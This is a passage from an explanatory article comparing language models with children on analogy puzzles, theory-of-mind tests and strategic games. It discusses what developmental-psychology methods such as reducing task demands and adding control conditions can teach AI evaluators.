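| Llama 3.1 405B | 79 | 74 | 27 |
| Claude 3.5 | 68 | 62 | 46 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60 | 39 | 14 |

The children did as well with symbols as with letters. GPT-4o scored far above them with letters but below them with symbols. Claude 3.5 scored about the same as the children with letters, but its score fell by 22 points with symbols, so the children's advantage with symbols did not come from being better at the original puzzles. A test that used only ordinary letters would not have shown this advantage.

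To look for the cause, Stevenson and colleagues tested each rule separately. The models could easily repeat a symbol, but often failed to find the one before it or the one two places after it. They also asked directly which symbol came before or after a given one, and Claude did well with all three lists, even though its puzzle scores had fallen. It could therefore find the right neighbour when asked directly and still fail to use that ability in a puzzle.

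Some details of the test may have made the models look weaker than they were. The models could use only ten tokens per answer, so they could not write out any working. The scoring also rejected some defensible answers, such as "gc" for someone who takes the rule to be "replace the last letter with c". Adults and children almost never answered this way, but such answers made up 13% of GPT-4o's responses and 21% of Gemma's. They reflect a different reading of the puzzle as much as a lack of skill.

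The children's result is limited too, because they all came from one Montessori school in the Netherlands. The models tested date from 2024 and did not include reasoning models. A reasoning model could number the symbols and work with the numbers, much as later models convert sums in base 7 to base 10. *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?* mentions an earlier study in which GPT-4 solved puzzles with new alphabets by writing and running a program that used roughly this method.

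### Working out what someone else believes

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, want or intend. In a classic test, a bag contains popcorn but is labelled "chocolate". Someone who has never looked inside finds the bag and reads the label. A child passes by answering that this person expects chocolate, even though the child knows the bag contains popcorn. Children generally begin to pass such tests at around age four.

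Michal Kosinski gave tests like this to 11 language models in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2024). According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote 40 new tasks, so that models could not have memorised them. Each task had eight versions, including some in which the person's belief was true, and a model had to get all eight right to solve the task. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) describes this as comparable to the performance of six-year-olds.

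Tomer Ullman had already responded to an early version of Kosinski's work in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023). He made small changes to the tests that removed the false belief, such as making the bag transparent so the person could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 often passed the original test but failed the altered one, answering as if the person could not see inside. Ullman concluded that its success on the original was probably not due to theory of mind.

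These results are compatible, because Ullman tested an older model than GPT-4. Kosinski's final study also used versions with true beliefs, which would reveal a model that always answered according to the label. But a model can pass 40 tasks of familiar types and still fail when someone changes them in a new way.

In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) found that reasoning models were consistently more robust to such changes and to different prompts. They wrote new tasks based on Ullman's alterations, since the published ones might have been in the models' training data. They think that reasoning models find the right answer more reliably and have not acquired a new kind of social reasoning. That is plausible, but they could switch reasoning off completely in only one model, Claude, so most of their comparisons were between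 models that also differed in other ways.

Models have also become better at acting on what someone believes. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tested whether models could plan actions that would lead a character to hold a particular belief. On the false-belief tasks, GPT-5 scored on average 25 points higher than people, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 21 points lower.

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used games in which a player has to anticipate an opponent. In one, an employee repeatedly chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. People and models played the employee against a program that adapted to their choices. Some models also played with a prompt that told them to predict the employer's move before choosing. The table shows the average points per round.

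| Model | Ordinary prompt | With a prediction first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | not tested |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 |

GPT-5, and GPT-4.1 with the prediction step, did about as well as people. DeepSeek and Gemini both earned much more with the new prompt, even though DeepSeek's predictions of its opponent's choices were no better than chance and Gemini's were worse. The prompt may have helped partly by making models less predictable, since groups that changed their choice more often also tended to earn more. GPT-5 did better than people in a version of rock-paper-scissors, where it adjusted to opponents who planned one or two steps further ahead.

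Children learn without schooling that other people can hold false beliefs, so the comparison would predict that models develop this understanding early and that it is robust. Instead, it was fragile at first and became strong only in advanced models. Reasoning training, which developers add late, seems to have made it more robust.

### Why early in children need not mean robust in models

A child sees objects disappear and reappear thousands of times before she can talk about it. A model trained only on text encounters this only where someone has described it, and people seldom write down what everyone knows, though they write many explanations of algebra. As Tan and colleagues note, language models get much more language than people do and much less of every other kind of data. Which tasks are easy or hard for a model may therefore depend on what people write about.

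A child can also walk round a table to see it from the other side, or drop a cup to find out what happens. A model trained on pictures gets images of many tables but cannot choose the viewpoint. This may be one reason why some models are poor at judging what another person can see.

Human children share inherited biology, which natural selection has shaped to cope with common disturbances. Developers choose a model's design and data, and can change either for the next version. Models may resemble one another because their developers made similar choices, so the resemblance gives little assurance about a model with a different design or data.

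Developers also train models in stages, first to predict text and then, in some cases, to follow instructions, reason at length or use tools. A late stage can strengthen a weak skill. For example, Lasbordes and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to reason in Swahili, and it came within a few points of a copy that reasoned in English. A late stage could also weaken an early skill if the new training neglected it. The order in which a model first acquired its skills may therefore be a poor guide to how robust they are at the end of training.

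Models can also have an advanced skill without the simpler ones that support it in people. Luo and colleagues suggest that this might make the advanced skill brittle, but it doesn't always. A pocket calculator multiplies reliably but can't count objects. Different mechanisms can produce the same ability, which philosophers call multiple realizability, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that this may undermine their argument. If a model can reason robustly without the skills that children learn first, their absence is a reason to test the model carefully, but not evidence that it will fail.

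Researchers could test the analogy with copies of one model saved at many points in its training. They would record when each skill first appeared, then change the wording, language and content of the tasks and measure how much accuracy the finished model lost. They would compare only skills with similar accuracy and similar amounts of relevant training text. If early skills still lost less accuracy, the order of learning would be a useful predictor of which skills hold up under such changes. This test is difficult at present for models that accept images. Tan and colleagues know of no prominent family of these models whose developers have released such copies.

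### What evaluators can borrow from developmental psychology

The gap between competence and performance is a familiar problem in research on children. A three-year-old may understand a story but fail a test because the question is long or she doesn't want to talk to a stranger. Frank (2023), in *Baby Steps in Evaluating the Capacities of Large Language Models*, argued that methods for studying children can help researchers find out what underlies a model's answers. This advice applies to anything that may fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested, whether or not it develops like a child.

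One method is to reduce task demands, which are what a test requires besides the ability it is meant to measure. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary Task Demands Mask the Capabilities of Smaller Language Models*, compared harder and easier ways of testing the same knowledge. For example, a researcher can test grammar by asking a model which of two sentences is correct, or by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to them. Comparing probabilities is less demanding because the model does not have to understand a question about grammar.

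Models scored lower when the test method was more demanding, and the drop in score was largest for models with fewer parameters or less training. Comparing models only on a demanding test can therefore exaggerate the difference in knowledge between large and small models.

While preparing their tests, Tan and colleagues found that the prompt can greatly affect a small model's score. Across prompts, Qwen 0.8B scored between 28% and 57% on mathematics and between 48% and 84% on vocabulary. Asking it to reason step by step gave its best mathematics score and its worst vocabulary score, so no single prompt was the least demanding for every task.

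An easier test gives better evidence of capability, but testing robustness requires the harder one as well. A nurse who needs the model to write down a dose isn't helped by its ability to pick the right one from a list of four. The difference between the two scores shows how much performance depends on the answer format.

Control conditions transfer to language models just as well. A model that always goes by the label would pass the original popcorn test for the wrong reason, but it would fail the version with a transparent bag. Stevenson and colleagues tested each rule separately to check whether the models had the parts of the skill before drawing conclusions about the whole. Each control rules out a specific alternative explanation, which a higher score on more questions of the same kind would not do.

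### Two ways to misjudge a model

People may credit a model with human understanding because its answers sound human, but they may also underestimate a model because they take humans as the standard. Millière and Rathkopf (2024) warn of two forms of this second error in *Anthropocentric Bias and the Possibility of Artificial Cognition*. Researchers may overlook something that prevents a capable model from showing what it can do, or they may dismiss a successful method because a person would not use it.

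In the letter puzzles, the ten-token limit may have kept some models from working out the answer, even though children managed without writing anything down. Someone might also refuse to count GPT-4's program as a solution because children don't solve the puzzles by writing code.

Millière and Rathkopf recommend combining careful experiments on behaviour with studies of what happens inside a model. How a model solves a task matters for robustness mainly because it determines when the skill will fail. A model that solves the puzzles by running code should handle any alphabet if it has a tool to run the code, but without that tool it may do worse than an eight-year-old.
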